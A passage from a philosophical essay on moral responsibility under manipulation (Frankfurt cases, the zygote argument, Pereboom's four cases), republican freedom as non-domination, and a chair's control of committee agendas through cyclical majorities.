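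Fischer holds that responsibility requires only guidance control. A person has this control over an action if the action comes from her own "moderately reasons-responsive mechanism". The mechanism is whatever process actually produces the action, such as ordinary deliberation. To test it, we keep the process and the laws of nature the same and change the person's reasons:

- The mechanism is *weakly* responsive if there is at least one possible situation in which she has a reason to do otherwise and does otherwise for that reason.
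- It is *moderately* responsive if she also recognises reasons in a minimally coherent pattern.
- It is *strongly* responsive if she would do otherwise whenever she had sufficient reason to.

Suppose Ana would have stayed if the surgeon had telephoned to say that Ben had nobody else. Her deliberation is then at least weakly responsive to reasons, even if she ignores several weaker reasons to stay. Requiring strong responsiveness would be too demanding, because nobody could then be responsible for giving in to temptation. Hypnosis fails the test if it would make her leave whatever the surgeon said. We test Ana's deliberation and ignore Black's device because her deliberation actually produced her decision.

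A selector can leave this kind of control in place even if it permits only one history. The surgeon's call may not happen in any feasible history, but the test is about what Ana would do in a *possible* situation, which can be one the selector has ruled out. The test therefore provides information about Ana, but little about how much the selector has left open.

Fischer calls his position semicompatibilism. He accepts that determinism and infallible foreknowledge would each take away the ability to do otherwise, but denies that responsibility depends on that ability. Hunt (2017) agrees with him about foreknowledge, since neither a forecaster's belief nor Black's readiness to intervene explains what the person does. He disagrees about determinism, because under determinism conditions from before the person's birth would be enough to explain what she does. Hunt is a source incompatibilist,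 meaning that he thinks a free action must originate in the person in a way that determinism rules out. His view clearly answers Fischer's question about what determinism threatens once we stop requiring alternatives. But Hunt admits that he has been vague about how much origination freedom needs, and if the standard is too high, nobody can meet it.

### Responsibility for an act and for its outcome

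Even if Ana is responsible for leaving, she may not be responsible for everything that follows. *The Inevitable* (Fischer and Ravizza, 1992) compares two outcomes that nobody in the right position could have prevented.

In one case, Sam decides to murder a mayor whose policies he dislikes. His friend Jack has secretly put a device in Sam's brain that will make him go through with the murder if he wavers. Sam doesn't waver, and he shoots the mayor. In the other case, called Missile, Elizabeth has already launched a missile at Washington. Joan can't stop it, but she uses a weapon to deflect it to a less crowded part of the city.

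Sam could not have prevented the mayor from being shot, and Joan could not have prevented the missile from hitting Washington. Yet Sam seems responsible for the fact that the mayor is shot, while Joan seems responsible only for which part of Washington the missile hits. The ability to prevent an outcome therefore can't explain the difference.

Fischer and Ravizza explain it by adding a second stage to the test. The mechanism that leads to the act must be responsive to reasons, and the outcome must also be sensitive to the act. To check the second part, we suppose the person had acted differently and leave out anything that didn't actually happen but would have started another route to the same outcome. Jack never activated his device, so we leave it out, and then the mayor lives if Sam doesn't fire. Elizabeth did launch the missile, so we leave it in, and it hits Washington whatever Joan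 does.

A selector that rules out only the history in which both Ana and Ben stay could produce either kind of case. At least one of them will leave, whatever Ana does. If Ana leaves, and the selector would have put Ben on the bus had she stayed, then she is responsible for the fact that somebody left, because the selector never had to act. But if Ben was already on the bus when she decided to leave, somebody was leaving anyway, and she is responsible only for being one of those who left.

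Failures to act are harder to classify. In a case called Sharks, John sees a child drowning, believes he could easily save it and walks on because he can't be bothered. Unknown to him, sharks would have eaten him before he reached the child. Fischer judges that John is responsible for not trying, but not for failing to save the child. This suggests that people are responsible for failing to do something only if they could have done it.

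Frankfurt objected that the judgment depends on what stops John. Suppose the water is safe, but if John had begun to consider a rescue, an irresistible desire to do something else would have driven the thought from his mind. He still can't save the child, yet he now seems responsible for failing to. Fischer accepts this and explains it in the same way as the difference between Sam and Joan. If John had moved his body in the right way, the child would have lived in the safe water but still died in the shark-infested water.

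*The Frankfurt Cases and Responsibility for Omissions* challenges this with an intermediate case, in which the sharks are in a pen that somebody would open if John jumped in. It argues that John isn't responsible for the child's death when the sharks swim free, so he isn't when they are penned, and so he isn't when a desire would have stopped him. The penned sharks are a problem for Fischer and Ravizza's test. Nobody actually opens the pen, so the test seems to require ignoring that somebody would have, and John then counts as responsible.

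Fischer reports a principle from Randolph Clarke that offers one way to resist the last step: a person is responsible for not doing something only if she would have done it had she intended to and tried. If John had tried, he would have failed with the sharks, whether or not they were penned, but he would have succeeded in the safe water. The principle sorts the three cases plausibly, but it has an odd consequence for selectors. A selector that lets people try and makes sure they fail relieves them of responsibility for failing, while one that stands ready to prevent them from even considering the action may leave them fully responsible, as long as it never has to act.

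### A designer who never has to watch

In *Free Will and Luck* (2006), Mele describes a goddess, Diana, who knows the laws and complete present state of her deterministic universe. She wants a certain event to happen in thirty years, and works out that a zygote (a fertilised egg) with a particular arrangement of atoms will grow into a man who will then decide to do something that brings it about. She makes the zygote and places it in a woman, Mary. The man, Ernie, grows up mentally healthy and self-controlled. Thirty years later he deliberates carefully, judges that the act is best and performs it. Nobody coerces him, and he meets every condition that compatibilists usually set for a free action.

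Fischer, in *The Zygote Argument remixed*, quotes the argument that Mele builds on this story. In slightly shortened form, it goes:

1. Because of how Diana produced his zygote in a deterministic universe, Ernie isn't free or morally responsible for anything.
2. As far as freedom and responsibility go, this doesn't differ significantly from how any normal zygote comes to exist in a deterministic universe.
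3. So determinism rules out free action and moral responsibility.

Mele himself doesn't accept the conclusion, because he is undecided about premise 1.

Frankfurt's defence of Ana doesn't help Ernie much. Without Black, Ana would have done the same thing for the same reasons, but without Diana there would have been no Ernie. Diana also leaves only one history in the feasible set, whereas Black leaves two. Diana never has to watch Ernie, because what she did thirty years earlier already ensured what he would do.

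Pereboom's four-case argument reaches a similar conclusion by smaller steps. It concerns Plum, the man whom scientists cause to reason selfishly before he decides to kill somebody. The killing is the same in each case, but the origin of Plum's reasoning changes:

1. Neuroscientists directly produce his selfish reasoning while he deliberates.
2. Neuroscientists design him at the start of his life so that he will usually reason selfishly, and leave him alone after that.
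3. His family and community train him to reason in this way when he is too young to resist.
4. Nobody sets out to shape him, and he reasons selfishly because of ordinary deterministic causes.

In every case, Plum acts on desires that he accepts, and his reasoning can respond to other reasons. Pereboom thinks Plum clearly isn't responsible in the first case and that no change from one case to the next makes him responsible. He concludes that Plum isn't responsible in the fourth case either, and that the best explanation for his lack of responsibility in all four is that factors beyond Plum's control determine what he does.

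### Accepting that Ernie is responsible

Michael McKenna replied to Pereboom in 2008 by reasoning from the fourth case back to the first. The two sides disagree about whether an ordinary person in a deterministic world can be responsible, so nobody should assume at the outset that Plum isn't responsible in the fourth case. If that question is open, and the differences between the cases don't matter, then it is also open in the first case. Pereboom answered that someone who is really undecided about the fourth case should be willing to learn from the first.

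Fischer makes a similar reply to Mele. He begins with a couple, John and Mary, whose contraception fails. Their son Ernie does something thirty years later, and compatibilists will say he does it freely. Ernie would surely be just as responsible if his parents had wanted a baby, hoped for a particular kind of baby, or even conceived him at that moment because they believed this would ensure a particular act thirty years later. He should still be responsible if Diana takes the place of John and Mary. In another version, a robot with no goals implants a zygote in Mary because a random-number generator shows 1. Fischer can't see why it should matter to Ernie's responsibility if Diana had implanted the same zygote on purpose.

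Fischer describes the result as a stalemate. People who start with Diana tend to conclude that nobody is responsible in a deterministic world, and people who start with John and Mary tend to conclude the opposite. The argument gives no reason to start with Diana. But Fischer grants that his own examples provide no positive support for compatibilism, which needs independent arguments.

This reply is easier to accept for Ernie than for Plum in the first case. Diana does nothing to Ernie after he comes into existence, while the neuroscientists interfere as Plum deliberates. Fischer's theory requires the mechanism to be the person's *own*, and a compatibilist could argue that reasoning produced by somebody else's equipment is not the person's own. That would excuse Plum in the first case without excusing Ernie.

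The weak point in Fischer's series is the move from the parents to the goddess Diana. John and Mary may intend their son to do something in thirty years, but they don't know how to bring it about, and if he does it, they have been lucky. Diana could have got a different act by choosing a different zygote. Someone who thinks she makes Ernie unfree will probably say the reason is this control, which Fischer's story about the parents leaves out.

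### Looking for a difference between Diana and nature

A compatibilist can instead accept that Ernie is unfree and reject premise 2. On this view, it matters that somebody effectively intended Ernie to do this particular thing and intervened to make sure of it. Nobody does that to ordinary people, even if determinism is true, so they can still be free.

Fischer's robot makes this hard to maintain. Suppose the robot and Diana would each implant the same zygote. The two Ernies would have the same thoughts, face the same situations and act for the same reasons. If one is free and the other isn't, Ernie's freedom depends on an intention somebody had before he existed, and nothing in his life could reveal which of the two he is.

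That isn't absurd. Even a perfect copy of a banknote is a forgery because of where it came from. Ernie could also have a complaint against Diana that he couldn't have against a robot, since she used him for her own purposes. If his act was wrong, she would be in no position to blame him for it. But these points concern Diana's relationship to Ernie. They might be a reason to hold her responsible as well, without making him any less responsible to the people he harmed.

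Mickelson (2020) also argues, in *The Zygote Argument Is Still Invalid*, that the conclusion doesn't follow from the premises. They show at most that nobody is free if determinism is true, not that determinism is the reason. The reason could instead be that nobody creates himself. Ernie didn't choose the nature from which he acts, and neither does anyone else, whether or not the laws of nature are deterministic. If this is why Ernie is unfree, he would still be unfree if determinism were false, which is as much a problem for libertarians as for compatibilists.

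In *Aborting the zygote argument* (2012), Stephen Kearns considers and rejects four ways of understanding Mele's argument, and extends his criticism to manipulation arguments in general. It is hard to say what Diana contributes. If her plan makes Ernie unfree, the conclusion doesn't extend to people whom nobody planned. If determinism alone makes him unfree, she is unnecessary to the argument. Defenders can reply that the story only makes the effect of determinism easier to notice. That would be useful, provided that people who excuse Ernie are responding to determinism and not to Diana.

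### How a manipulator's intentions affect blame

Phillips and Shaw, in *Manipulating morality* (2015), tested whether people blame a person less when somebody else intended what he did. In their first experiment, 78 people read about a government that destroys farm machinery and food stores. A group of hungry workers then hears that a village has food to spare, raids it and kills innocent people. In one version the government planned all of this to start a war, and in the other it destroyed the food by accident. Neither version suggests that the workers know what the government intended.

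Average agreement that the workers should be blamed was 5.32 when the shortage was an accident and 4.35 when it was part of a plan, a difference of about 0.6 standard deviations. Blame for the government was higher when the shortage was planned, at 6.27 compared with 5.05.

People might have blamed the workers less simply because they blamed the government more. In a second experiment, with 334 people, the government always had a plan, but the workers attacked either the village it had in mind or a different one. Blame for the government was almost the same in both versions, but blame for the workers was 3.89 when they attacked the intended village and 4.27 when they attacked the other one. This difference is small, about 0.2 standard deviations. The versions also differed in whether the government had known what would happen, so foreknowledge could account for some of the difference.

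The last experiment used four stories and 300 people. Blame for the person who did the harm fell from 5.15 to 4.20 when a third party had intended the harm. Some participants also rated whether the third party *made* the person do it, and their average rating rose from 3.51 to 5.27. Others rated whether the *situation* caused the act, and the third party's intention made no detectable difference to their ratings. Phillips and Shaw conclude that people see the third party as controlling the person from a distance, even though they don't think the plan put him under any more pressure. The ratings of control also statistically accounted for part of the drop in blame, but this doesn't by itself establish that one judgment produces the other.

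The effect seems to require that someone intends the person's act, not only its result. Phillips and Shaw contrast their findings with a 2008 experiment by Lagnado and Channon, in which a wife gives her sick husband an overdose and the ambulance centre then ignores her call. People didn't blame the ambulance centre any less when the overdose was deliberate. The wife wanted her husband to die, but she didn't plan for the centre to ignore her.

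Diana plans Ernie's act, so people would probably blame him somewhat less than they would blame the robot's Ernie. But the workers in the first experiment were hungry, whereas Ernie is under no pressure, and people blamed even the workers a good deal when the government had planned everything. The results give little support to the claim that Ernie isn't responsible for *anything*.

They also raise a problem for the zygote argument on either interpretation. If people are right to treat Diana's intention as relevant, she differs significantly from ordinary deterministic causes, and premise 2 is false. If they are wrong, their reluctance to blame Ernie is partly a mistake, which makes it weaker evidence for premise 1. A libertarian can still defend premise 1 on the grounds that determinism by itself makes Ernie unfree, but that is the conclusion the argument was supposed to establish.

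## A master who never interferes

Black, Diana and the other controllers all wanted a particular result, and the question was whether the person they controlled was responsible for it. Political philosophers ask about a person's relationship to anyone who could stop her, including someone who doesn't want to. Suppose Marcus owns a slave called Ana. The law allows him to do whatever he likes with her, but he is kind, has no plans for her and lets her do as she pleases, whether she wants to leave town or stay.

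Nothing here threatens Ana's free will. She has two options, she chooses between them for her own reasons, and the same histories are open to her as to Clara, the free woman next door. If freedom is the absence of interference, Ana is also largely free in that sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that anyone who holds this view of freedom must accept the same conclusion about the slaves of a well-meaning master, which some people find deeply counterintuitive.

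The philosopher Philip Pettit and the historian Quentin Skinner reject it. They revived an idea of freedom that they call republican, after the Roman republic. In Dahl and Nexø's summary, they both argue that a husband can dominate his wife, a master his slave and an almighty king his subject without interfering with them. In *Domination and Subordination* (2026), Pettit explains that for the Romans a slave was unfree because he depended on his master's will, however much latitude the master gave him. The law protected a free person's ability to choose as she wished, whatever anyone else wanted her to do.

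### What makes a power dominating

*Preserving Republican Freedom* (Lovett and Pettit 2019) defines freedom in a single choice as non-domination. On this definition, a person is free to do something or not to do it to the extent that nobody has an uncontrolled ability to interfere voluntarily in her choice.

Pettit counts more than force as interference. He includes removing an option, replacing it with another (for example, by attaching a penalty to it), misrepresenting it, and credibly threatening to do any of these. He gives the example of an employer who could fire employees for speaking out about the government but lets them say what they like at election time. They speak without interference, but only because the employer permits it.

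The word "uncontrolled" matters because some people who interfere don't dominate anyone. Simpson (2017), in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom*, illustrates Pettit's view with a locked drinks cabinet. Suppose Clara wants to drink less, so she gives Ben the key and makes him promise to return it only if she asks a day in advance. If she asks for the key when she wants a drink at once and Ben refuses, he interferes with her choice, but on terms she set. If he kept the key for his own reasons, he would dominate her, even if he did it for her own good.

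Republicans disagree about who has to do the controlling. Some think the person herself must do it, directly or indirectly, while others think her allies or well-designed laws can do it for her. Lovett and Pettit report wide agreement that the control must protect her whatever she wants and, more importantly, whatever the powerful person wants. Marcus's conscience doesn't meet this condition, because he may believe that interfering with Ana would be wrong and still do it one day out of weakness or malice. According to Simpson, Pettit would count an inner obstacle only if it made Marcus unable to interfere, as a phobia might.

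Republicans used to call uncontrolled power "arbitrary", which caused confusion. Pettit distinguishes an arbitrary power to interfere, which nobody checks, from a power to interfere arbitrarily. Marcus's power is arbitrary in the first sense even if he would only use it for excellent reasons.

Somebody can always interfere with some trivial choice, so Pettit also defines what it is to be free as a *person*. A free person has adequate protection, equal to other people's, in the basic liberties. These are important choices that everyone can exercise at the same time, such as speaking, moving house and making contracts. Protection is adequate if people can look one another in the eye without anyone's power to interfere giving them reason for fear or deference. The law doesn't have to provide all the protection, since the prospect of general disapproval may be enough to restrain a rich neighbour.

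### The argument against Berlin

The twentieth-century philosopher Isaiah Berlin compared a person's options to doors and argued that freedom depends on how many are open, not only on whether the one she wants to go through is. In a 2011 article, Pettit argued that anyone who accepts Berlin's reasoning should go one step further. His argument has two halves, which we can follow by giving Marcus the key to the town gate:

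1. Suppose that freedom required only that the option a person chooses be open. Hobbes held something like this.
2. If Marcus locked the gate while Ana wanted to leave, she would be unfree. But she could then become free by getting herself to want to stay.
3. Nobody can become free just by adapting her wishes to a locked gate.
4. So freedom requires that all her options be open, including those she doesn't want. Berlin stopped here.
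5. Suppose that freedom required nothing more than this. If Marcus kept the gate locked because he disliked Ana, she could become free by flattering him until he unlocked it.
6. Nobody can become free just by ingratiating herself with whoever holds the key.
7. So freedom requires that her options be open whatever Marcus wants. He must not have uncontrolled power to close them.

The argument from adaptation, in steps 1 to 4, is hard to resist. When Ana changes her wishes, the gate stays locked and she can do no more than before. But in the argument from ingratiation, in steps 5 to 7, the gate opens once Marcus gives in and Ana can walk through it, so it is less obvious that she is no freer than before.

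A defender of non-interference can also explain why flattery doesn't make Ana fully free. She can flatter Marcus or not, and she can leave or stay, which gives four histories. If he would lock the gate unless she flattered him, the history in which she leaves without flattering him isn't feasible. The other three were feasible all along. Her flattery doesn't make any new history feasible and only brings about one that already was. On this account, Ana lacks the freedom to leave with her dignity intact because of what Marcus would do.

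This reply works for a master who would react badly to rudeness. The kindly Marcus would unlock the gate however rude Ana was, so all four histories are feasible. Defenders of non-interference therefore can't point to a history that is closed to her. They must either call her free or find some way that his unused power reduces her freedom.

### How likely the master is to interfere

Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, who defend freedom as non-interference, think that probability can explain most of what is wrong with having a master who never interferes. According to *Liberal vs. Republican Notions of Freedom*, they hold that a person's freedom at a given time depends partly on how likely it is, at that time, that somebody will interfere with her later. If interference is likely, she is less free, even if nobody ends up interfering. People with masters are usually more likely to be interfered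 with than people without, so they are usually less free.

A small calculation shows where this agrees with Pettit and where it doesn't. The chance that somebody interferes with a choice is the chance that he wants to, multiplied by the chance that he succeeds if he wants to. Suppose Ana and Clara each make one important choice a day for a year, and each day is independent of the others. Ana has either a strict master, who wants to interfere one time in 100, or Marcus, who never wants to. Clara has no master, but her hostile neighbour wants to interfere one time in ten, and when he does, the law stops him 99 times out of 100.

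| | Chance that he wants to interfere | Chance that he succeeds if he wants to | Chance of interference with one choice | Chance of a year without interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict master | 1 in 100 | Certain | 1 in 100 | 0.99³⁶⁵, or about 2.6% |
| Marcus | None | Certain | None | 100% |
| Clara's neighbour | 1 in 10 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.999³⁶⁵, or about 69% |

Probability can explain a lot in the case of the strict master. Even a 1% interference rate leaves Ana with almost no chance of carrying out a plan that takes a year of uninterrupted choices. But if we go by the last column, Ana is freer under Marcus than Clara is with no master.

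Carter and Kramer can reply that nobody in Ana's position could know that Marcus is so reliable. If, on the evidence, he is equally likely to be the strict master or the kind one, her chance of a year without interference falls to about 51%, which is lower than Clara's. This is a fair description of real slavery, but it makes Ana's unfreedom depend on how much anyone can know about Marcus. As Goldwater notes, Carter and Kramer concede that their view makes whether a slave suffers interference a matter of likelihood and contingent fact, which Pettit finds inadequate. Kramer accepts the consequence in a case that Simpson describes, where a gentle giant could overpower everyone but lives alone, gathering food and meditating. Kramer says the giant dominates people without making them any less free.

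Republicans care about the chance that a powerful person succeeds *if* he wants to interfere. That chance is the same for both masters and much lower for Clara's neighbour. Lovett and Pettit want the chance of non-interference to be as high as possible in each situation where someone might want to interfere, however unlikely that situation is. They also grant that the subject of a kindly master may be better off than the subject of a cruel one. Laborde's *Being Free, Feeling Free* (2024) gives probability a larger role within republican theory, describing people as unfree if they face a *risk* of arbitrary interference.

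I think the table shows two things worth knowing about a life, and that neither can replace the other. The last column shows what Ana can expect, but not that the outcome is up to Marcus, which would still be true if he were perfectly predictable. Carter (2008), in *How are Power and Unfreedom Related?*, allows that liberal and republican definitions might give the same verdicts only because two distinct things tend to occur together, but in Marcus's case one occurs without the other.

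### Strangers who could combine

If power makes people unfree even when it goes unused, people may be unfree far too often. Simpson imagines a slave with three masters, any two of whom could interfere with him together, though none could alone. In one version, one master is eager to interfere and the other two are kind and refuse to help. Simpson thinks the slave is plainly unfree, because he depends on the two who refuse. In another version, all three are kind. The slave is safer, but he still has reason to keep them happy, and only their goodwill protects him. Simpson argues that if dependence on goodwill was the problem with a single master, it must be the problem here too.

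The same reasoning applies to people who have no masters. Clara shares her town with 32 other residents, who can form 4,294,967,263 different groups of two or more. Many of these groups could overpower her. The police can protect her from some of them, but the police could also combine against her.

Simpson adds that republicans can't simply deny that such loose groups have any power. A state strong enough to protect Clara from her neighbours could itself become her master unless something prevents it. Pettit answers that the people control the state, ultimately because they would resist if it abused its power. But the people aren't an organised body with a will of its own. If they have this power merely because they *could* act together, then so do the neighbours who could act together against Clara. If they don't have it, nobody controls the state. Simpson concludes that republican freedom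 is impossible and that freedom must partly depend on other people's virtue.

Lovett and Pettit answer that being able to form a team isn't enough. They describe a woman who jogs through a park every evening. Any two people who live nearby could attack her successfully, and we can even suppose that two particular residents would both like to. They still can't do it together unless three conditions hold:

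- Each of them wants them to attack her together.
- Each knows that the other wants this, and each knows that the other knows.
- Both know of an obvious way to go about it, such as a time and place to meet.

A group dominates someone only if it is a *capable* team, meaning that its members need only a shared wish in order to act. Lovett and Pettit give the example of a café in the American South in the early twentieth century. The white customers all know that if one of them orders a Black customer to leave, the others will support him, so they dominate the Black customer even if nobody says a word. In a healthy society, people who would like to attack a stranger can't easily find each other, because anyone who proposed it would be condemned. Citizens of that society may still be well prepared to resist a government that breaks the constitution.

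This is a good answer for large towns full of strangers, and it shows that the same people can be a capable team for one purpose and not for another. It works less well for small groups. Lovett and Pettit accept that the slave of three uncoordinated masters may have good reason to fear them, because the masters could easily reach an agreement. But they insist that the masters don't yet dominate him and that he fears the chance that they soon will. His freedom then depends on whether the masters have had a short conversation, which seems too small a difference to matter so much.

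Simpson's example of a village in India is harder still. A Dalit, a member of a caste that others treated as untouchable, draws water from a well that upper castes also use. The villagers once lynched people for this, but each of them has since come to reject caste. They know one another so well that they would hardly need a plan to attack him, so they may count as a capable team restrained only by their convictions. Republicans would then have to say that the villagers still dominate him, although it is hard to see how any further change of mind on their part could help him. Simpson seems right that freedom in communities like this one depends on virtue.

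Moen (2023), in *Freedom and its unavoidable trade-off*, concludes that republican freedom may be possible, but that its demand for protection is too vague to be sure. Christian List and Laura Valentini proposed a more demanding ideal, "freedom as independence", as a midway position. On this view, the mere possibility of a constraint makes a person unfree. Carter and Shnayderman (2018), in *The Impossibility of “Freedom as Independence”*, object that this would make everyone unfree everywhere, and Moen also considers the ideal impossible.

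### Whether the complaint is about inferiority

Niko Kolodny thinks republicans have misidentified what is wrong with having a master. In *Individualism, Systematic Domination, and Democratic Representation*, Kolodny (2025) calls the worry about domination an "unstable amalgam" of two other concerns. People want protection against others who might invade their lives, and they don't want to rank below anyone in a social hierarchy. Marcus will never invade Ana's life, so the first concern gives her little to complain about. But she still ranks below him, however kind he is.

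This explains what is wrong with having a kindly master without making every possible gang a threat to freedom. The strangers in a café could throw Clara out, but none of them ranks above her. It also covers wrongs that involve no power to interfere with anybody. Kolodny imagines a society in which many drivers pick up white hitchhikers and nobody picks up Black ones. A driver who doesn't stop hasn't interfered with anyone's choice, yet white people can count on others in a way that Black people can't. Similarly, a law could announce a harsher penalty for assaulting a white person than for assaulting a Black person, even though both penalties deter equally well. Nobody would be more exposed to attack, but the law would express more concern for white victims than for Black ones.

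Pettit replies that inferiority, as Kolodny describes it, depends too much on what people think and feel. He reads Kolodny as saying that greater power makes one person inferior to another only if the stronger one uses or welcomes it or the weaker one submits to it. Marcus could then end Ana's inferiority by being embarrassed about owning her and never mentioning it, provided she didn't defer to him, even though he could still sell her. Pettit also considers someone who learns only afterwards that another person had power over her for years. She discovers that she was badly placed all that time, though she never felt it.

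If Pettit reads him correctly, Kolodny's account needs to change, since an owner's embarrassment shouldn't be enough to make a slave his equal. But Kolodny could count the owner's legal power itself as part of the hierarchy, whatever the owner and slave feel about it. His account would then explain Ana's case at least as well as Pettit's does. It has a more important limit when the selector isn't human, because Kolodny holds that only natural persons can be superior or inferior to one another. Ana could object to being a human owner's inferior, but she couldn't make the same objection to a god or a corporation. Any complaint she has against them must be about what they can do to her, which is closer to what republicans say.

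### A selector that can never act again

Suppose Marcus stops being kind, blocks the only road out of town with a landslide that nobody can clear, and dies without an heir. Ana can no longer leave. Marcus dominated her while he lived, and the landslide was his interference. But by the republican definition, domination requires an agent who has the power to interfere. Nobody now has Marcus's power to make Ana's situation better or worse at will, so she has no master.

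The power to interfere doesn't have to last long to count as domination. Lovett and Pettit say that an armed mugger who finds you alone in a park at night dominates you whether or not he attacks, though only in that situation. A selector that can act just once is in a similar position when it acts, if there are people for it to act on. If it acts before any people exist and then loses its power, it never dominates anyone, however few futures it leaves open to those who come later.

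Oddly, Marcus dominates Ana while he keeps every road open, but not after he has closed the road for good and died. If he had lived and been able to clear it, she would have had a master but also some hope of leaving. Non-domination therefore can't be the only measure of how free a selector leaves people. We also have to ask which histories remain feasible, since a dead selector may have left very few.

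The same test separates some of the selectors in earlier cases. If Diana lost her powers after making Ernie's zygote, she wouldn't dominate him as an adult, even though she had settled what he would do. A creator who sends Ana a letter and remains able to intervene in her life does dominate her by this definition. Bergmann's point that a perfect creator would act from love doesn't change this, because Marcus is also kind and still dominates Ana. A selector that wants to leave people free in the republican sense has to give up its power over them or put that power under their control. If Marcus leaves the road open, frees Ana by law and can't reverse this, she has both her options and her independence. If he only promised to leave her alone, she would have the options but not the independence.

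A selector that is gone can no longer dominate anyone, but the history it picked can still contain masters. If the law in that history makes Ana the property of Marcus, he dominates her.

### A selector that is nobody

Suppose instead that a storm causes the landslide. Ana is just as stuck, but the storm doesn't dominate her, since only individuals and organised groups can interfere voluntarily. According to Pettit, the dominating agent must also know about its power, because someone who doesn't know he could interfere isn't really able to. If the document that makes Ana the property of Marcus lies unread in a drawer, he doesn't dominate her until he learns of it, whether or not she knows about it herself.

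A storm also leaves Ana no one to flatter. The same would be true of a machine that locked one of the town's gates at random each morning, if nobody could alter it. She might hate the machine and plan her life around it, but she would have no reason to defer to anyone. If the mayor could reset the machine whenever he liked, she would have a reason to defer to him, even if he never reset it.

Customs are harder to classify, because people make them but nobody controls them. Lovett and Pettit say that social structures dominate people only in a derived sense, by giving power to particular individuals, as laws and customs once did for husbands. Dorothea Gädeke argues that a woman can suffer *systemic* domination from sexist norms even if she avoids depending on any particular man, because everyone who follows those norms limits what she can do. Kolodny answers that it is hard to make sense of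 domination without some person, group or thing that dominates. He would describe the woman's situation as inferior standing.

On the republican definition, Gädeke's woman can have no master and still have a serious complaint about how few choices she has. But a person may control a selector that looks impersonal. If a rule determines which gates are open, anyone who can rewrite the rule as he pleases has the kind of power that Marcus had. He may never need force, since Pettit counts setting the agenda as one way of removing an option.

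## A chair who sets the options on which others vote

The chair of a committee can often get the result she wants by deciding the order in which the members vote on the options. Unlike someone who keeps a gate locked, she doesn't have to remove an option. She doesn't have to threaten or mislead anybody either, and she may not have a vote herself.

### Three voters who go round in a circle

Suppose the town has some money for its bus service, and Ana, Ben and Clara have to decide how to spend it. There are three proposals: an additional bus (A), a bigger bus (B) and cheaper tickets (C). From best to worst, they rank the proposals as follows:

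- Ana: A, B, C
- Ben: B, C, A
- Clara: C, A, B

A beats B because Ana and Clara prefer it. Ana and Ben vote for B over C, and Ben and Clara vote for C over A. Whichever proposal the committee adopts, two of its three members would have preferred one of the others.

The chair holds two votes, the first between two of the proposals and the second between the winner and the third. If the first vote is between B and C, B wins and then loses to A. If it is between C and A, C wins and then loses to B. If it is between A and B, A wins and then loses to C. So if the members always vote for what they prefer, the chair can get the result she wants by keeping her favourite until last.

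A complete history here consists of the chair's agenda and every vote. Three members vote twice each, so there are 2⁶ = 64 histories for each of the three agendas, or 192 in all. When the chair picks an agenda, she rules out 128 of them. The members can't change that, but they still have plenty of choice among the 64 that remain. If B meets C first, A wins in 32 of these, B in 16 and C in 16. Any two members could get the bigger bus by voting for it twice.

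The chair hasn't ruled out any result. She gets A because she knows how the members rank the proposals, much as the creator knew what Ana would do if a letter came. But the chair doesn't need infallible knowledge of anyone's choices, and her agenda gives no member a reason to say their vote wasn't free.

### Voters who look ahead

Under the first agenda, Ben votes for B against C, B wins, and the committee then adopts A, which he likes least. If he had thought ahead to the second vote, he would have seen that B would lose to A.

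When B meets C first and the winner meets A, everyone can work out that A would beat B in the second vote but lose to C. The first vote therefore decides whether A or C wins overall. Ben and Clara prefer C to A, so they both vote for C, which goes on to win. Only Ben has changed his vote, and he did it by voting against his favourite.

The same reasoning gives the results for the other agendas:

| First vote | Held back | Result if members vote for what they prefer | Result if they look ahead |
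|---|---|---|---|
| B against C | A | A | C |
| C against A | B | B | A |
| A against B | C | C | B |

The chair can still get any of the three results when the members look ahead. To get A, she now has to hold back B, the proposal that A beats, until the last vote. The members' foresight hurts her only if she doesn't expect it. For example, a chair who wants the extra bus and thinks everybody will vote naively ends up with cheaper tickets.

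She could avoid this risk by putting only two proposals to a single vote, so that the members have no later vote to anticipate. If she drops C, A wins. If she drops A, B wins, and if she drops B, C wins. This kind of power is cruder because it removes one of the possible results, and the members are more likely to notice.

The order of voting matters only because the members' preferences form a cycle. If Clara ranked the bigger bus (B) above the additional one, B would beat both other proposals and win on every agenda, whether or not anyone looked ahead. The chair could stop B only by leaving it off the list. Three people can rank three proposals in 216 ways, and only 12 of these produce a cycle. If all 216 were equally likely, a chair who could choose only the order would have this power about 6% of the time.

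### How far a chair can lead a committee

Cycles are much harder to avoid when proposals can differ by degrees in more than one respect. Suppose the committee has to decide how much to spend on buses and how much on fares. Each proposal is then a point on a graph, with one amount on each axis. Each member has an ideal point and prefers proposals closer to it.

McKelvey (1976), in *Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control*, proved that if every point on the map would lose a majority vote to some other point, a series of majority votes can lead from any point to any other. A point that loses to no other is rare. With three voters, one exists only if their ideal points lie on a straight line. Without such a point, a chair who knows the members' ideal points and can make as many proposals as she likes can lead them from any starting point to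 the outcome she wants.

McKelvey (1979) later showed, in *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models*, that this doesn't depend on measuring preferences by distance. He assumes only that small changes in a proposal make small differences to how much people like it, and that no two people's preferences coincide in any region of the map, however small. An agenda can then lead even to a proposal that everybody likes less than some alternative.

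The bus committee can illustrate how this happens. Let D be the additional bus delayed by a month. Everyone prefers A to D, but the delay is a small matter, so each member ranks D just below A:

- Ana: A, D, B, C
- Ben: B, C, A, D
- Clara: C, A, D, B

The chair starts with A and puts C against it, and C wins. She then proposes B, which beats C with the votes of Ana and Ben. Finally she proposes D, and Ana and Clara prefer it to B. In three majority votes, the committee has replaced the additional bus with the same bus a month late, which all three members consider worse. If they had looked ahead from the start, they would have ended up with C.

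A real chair would find it harder to lead people a long way. In *Limits on Agenda Control*, Feld, Grofman and Miller find that a committee is much easier to move towards the centre of the map than away from it. They use a circle called the yolk, the smallest circle that touches or crosses every line dividing the voters' ideal points evenly. When members judge proposals by distance, a winning proposal can be at most one yolk's width further from the yolk's centre than the proposal it beats. If the yolk is €1,000 wide and the chair wants to end up €10,000 further out, she needs at least ten votes. By then the members will probably have noticed where she is taking them, or somebody else will have made a proposal. McKelvey's theorem shows that a path exists, but a chair needs time, good information and a monopoly on proposals to follow it.

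### The flying club

Committees often narrow their options before choosing between them, and the wording of the first question can then settle the result. Suppose that each member supports whichever side includes their favourite, and that the chair can start with any of three questions that all sound sensible. If she asks whether to spend the money on vehicles or on tickets, Ana and Ben outvote Clara, and A then beats B. If she asks whether to run a second bus (A), Ben and Clara say no, and B then beats C. If she asks whether to replace the present bus (B), Ana and Clara say no, and C then beats A.

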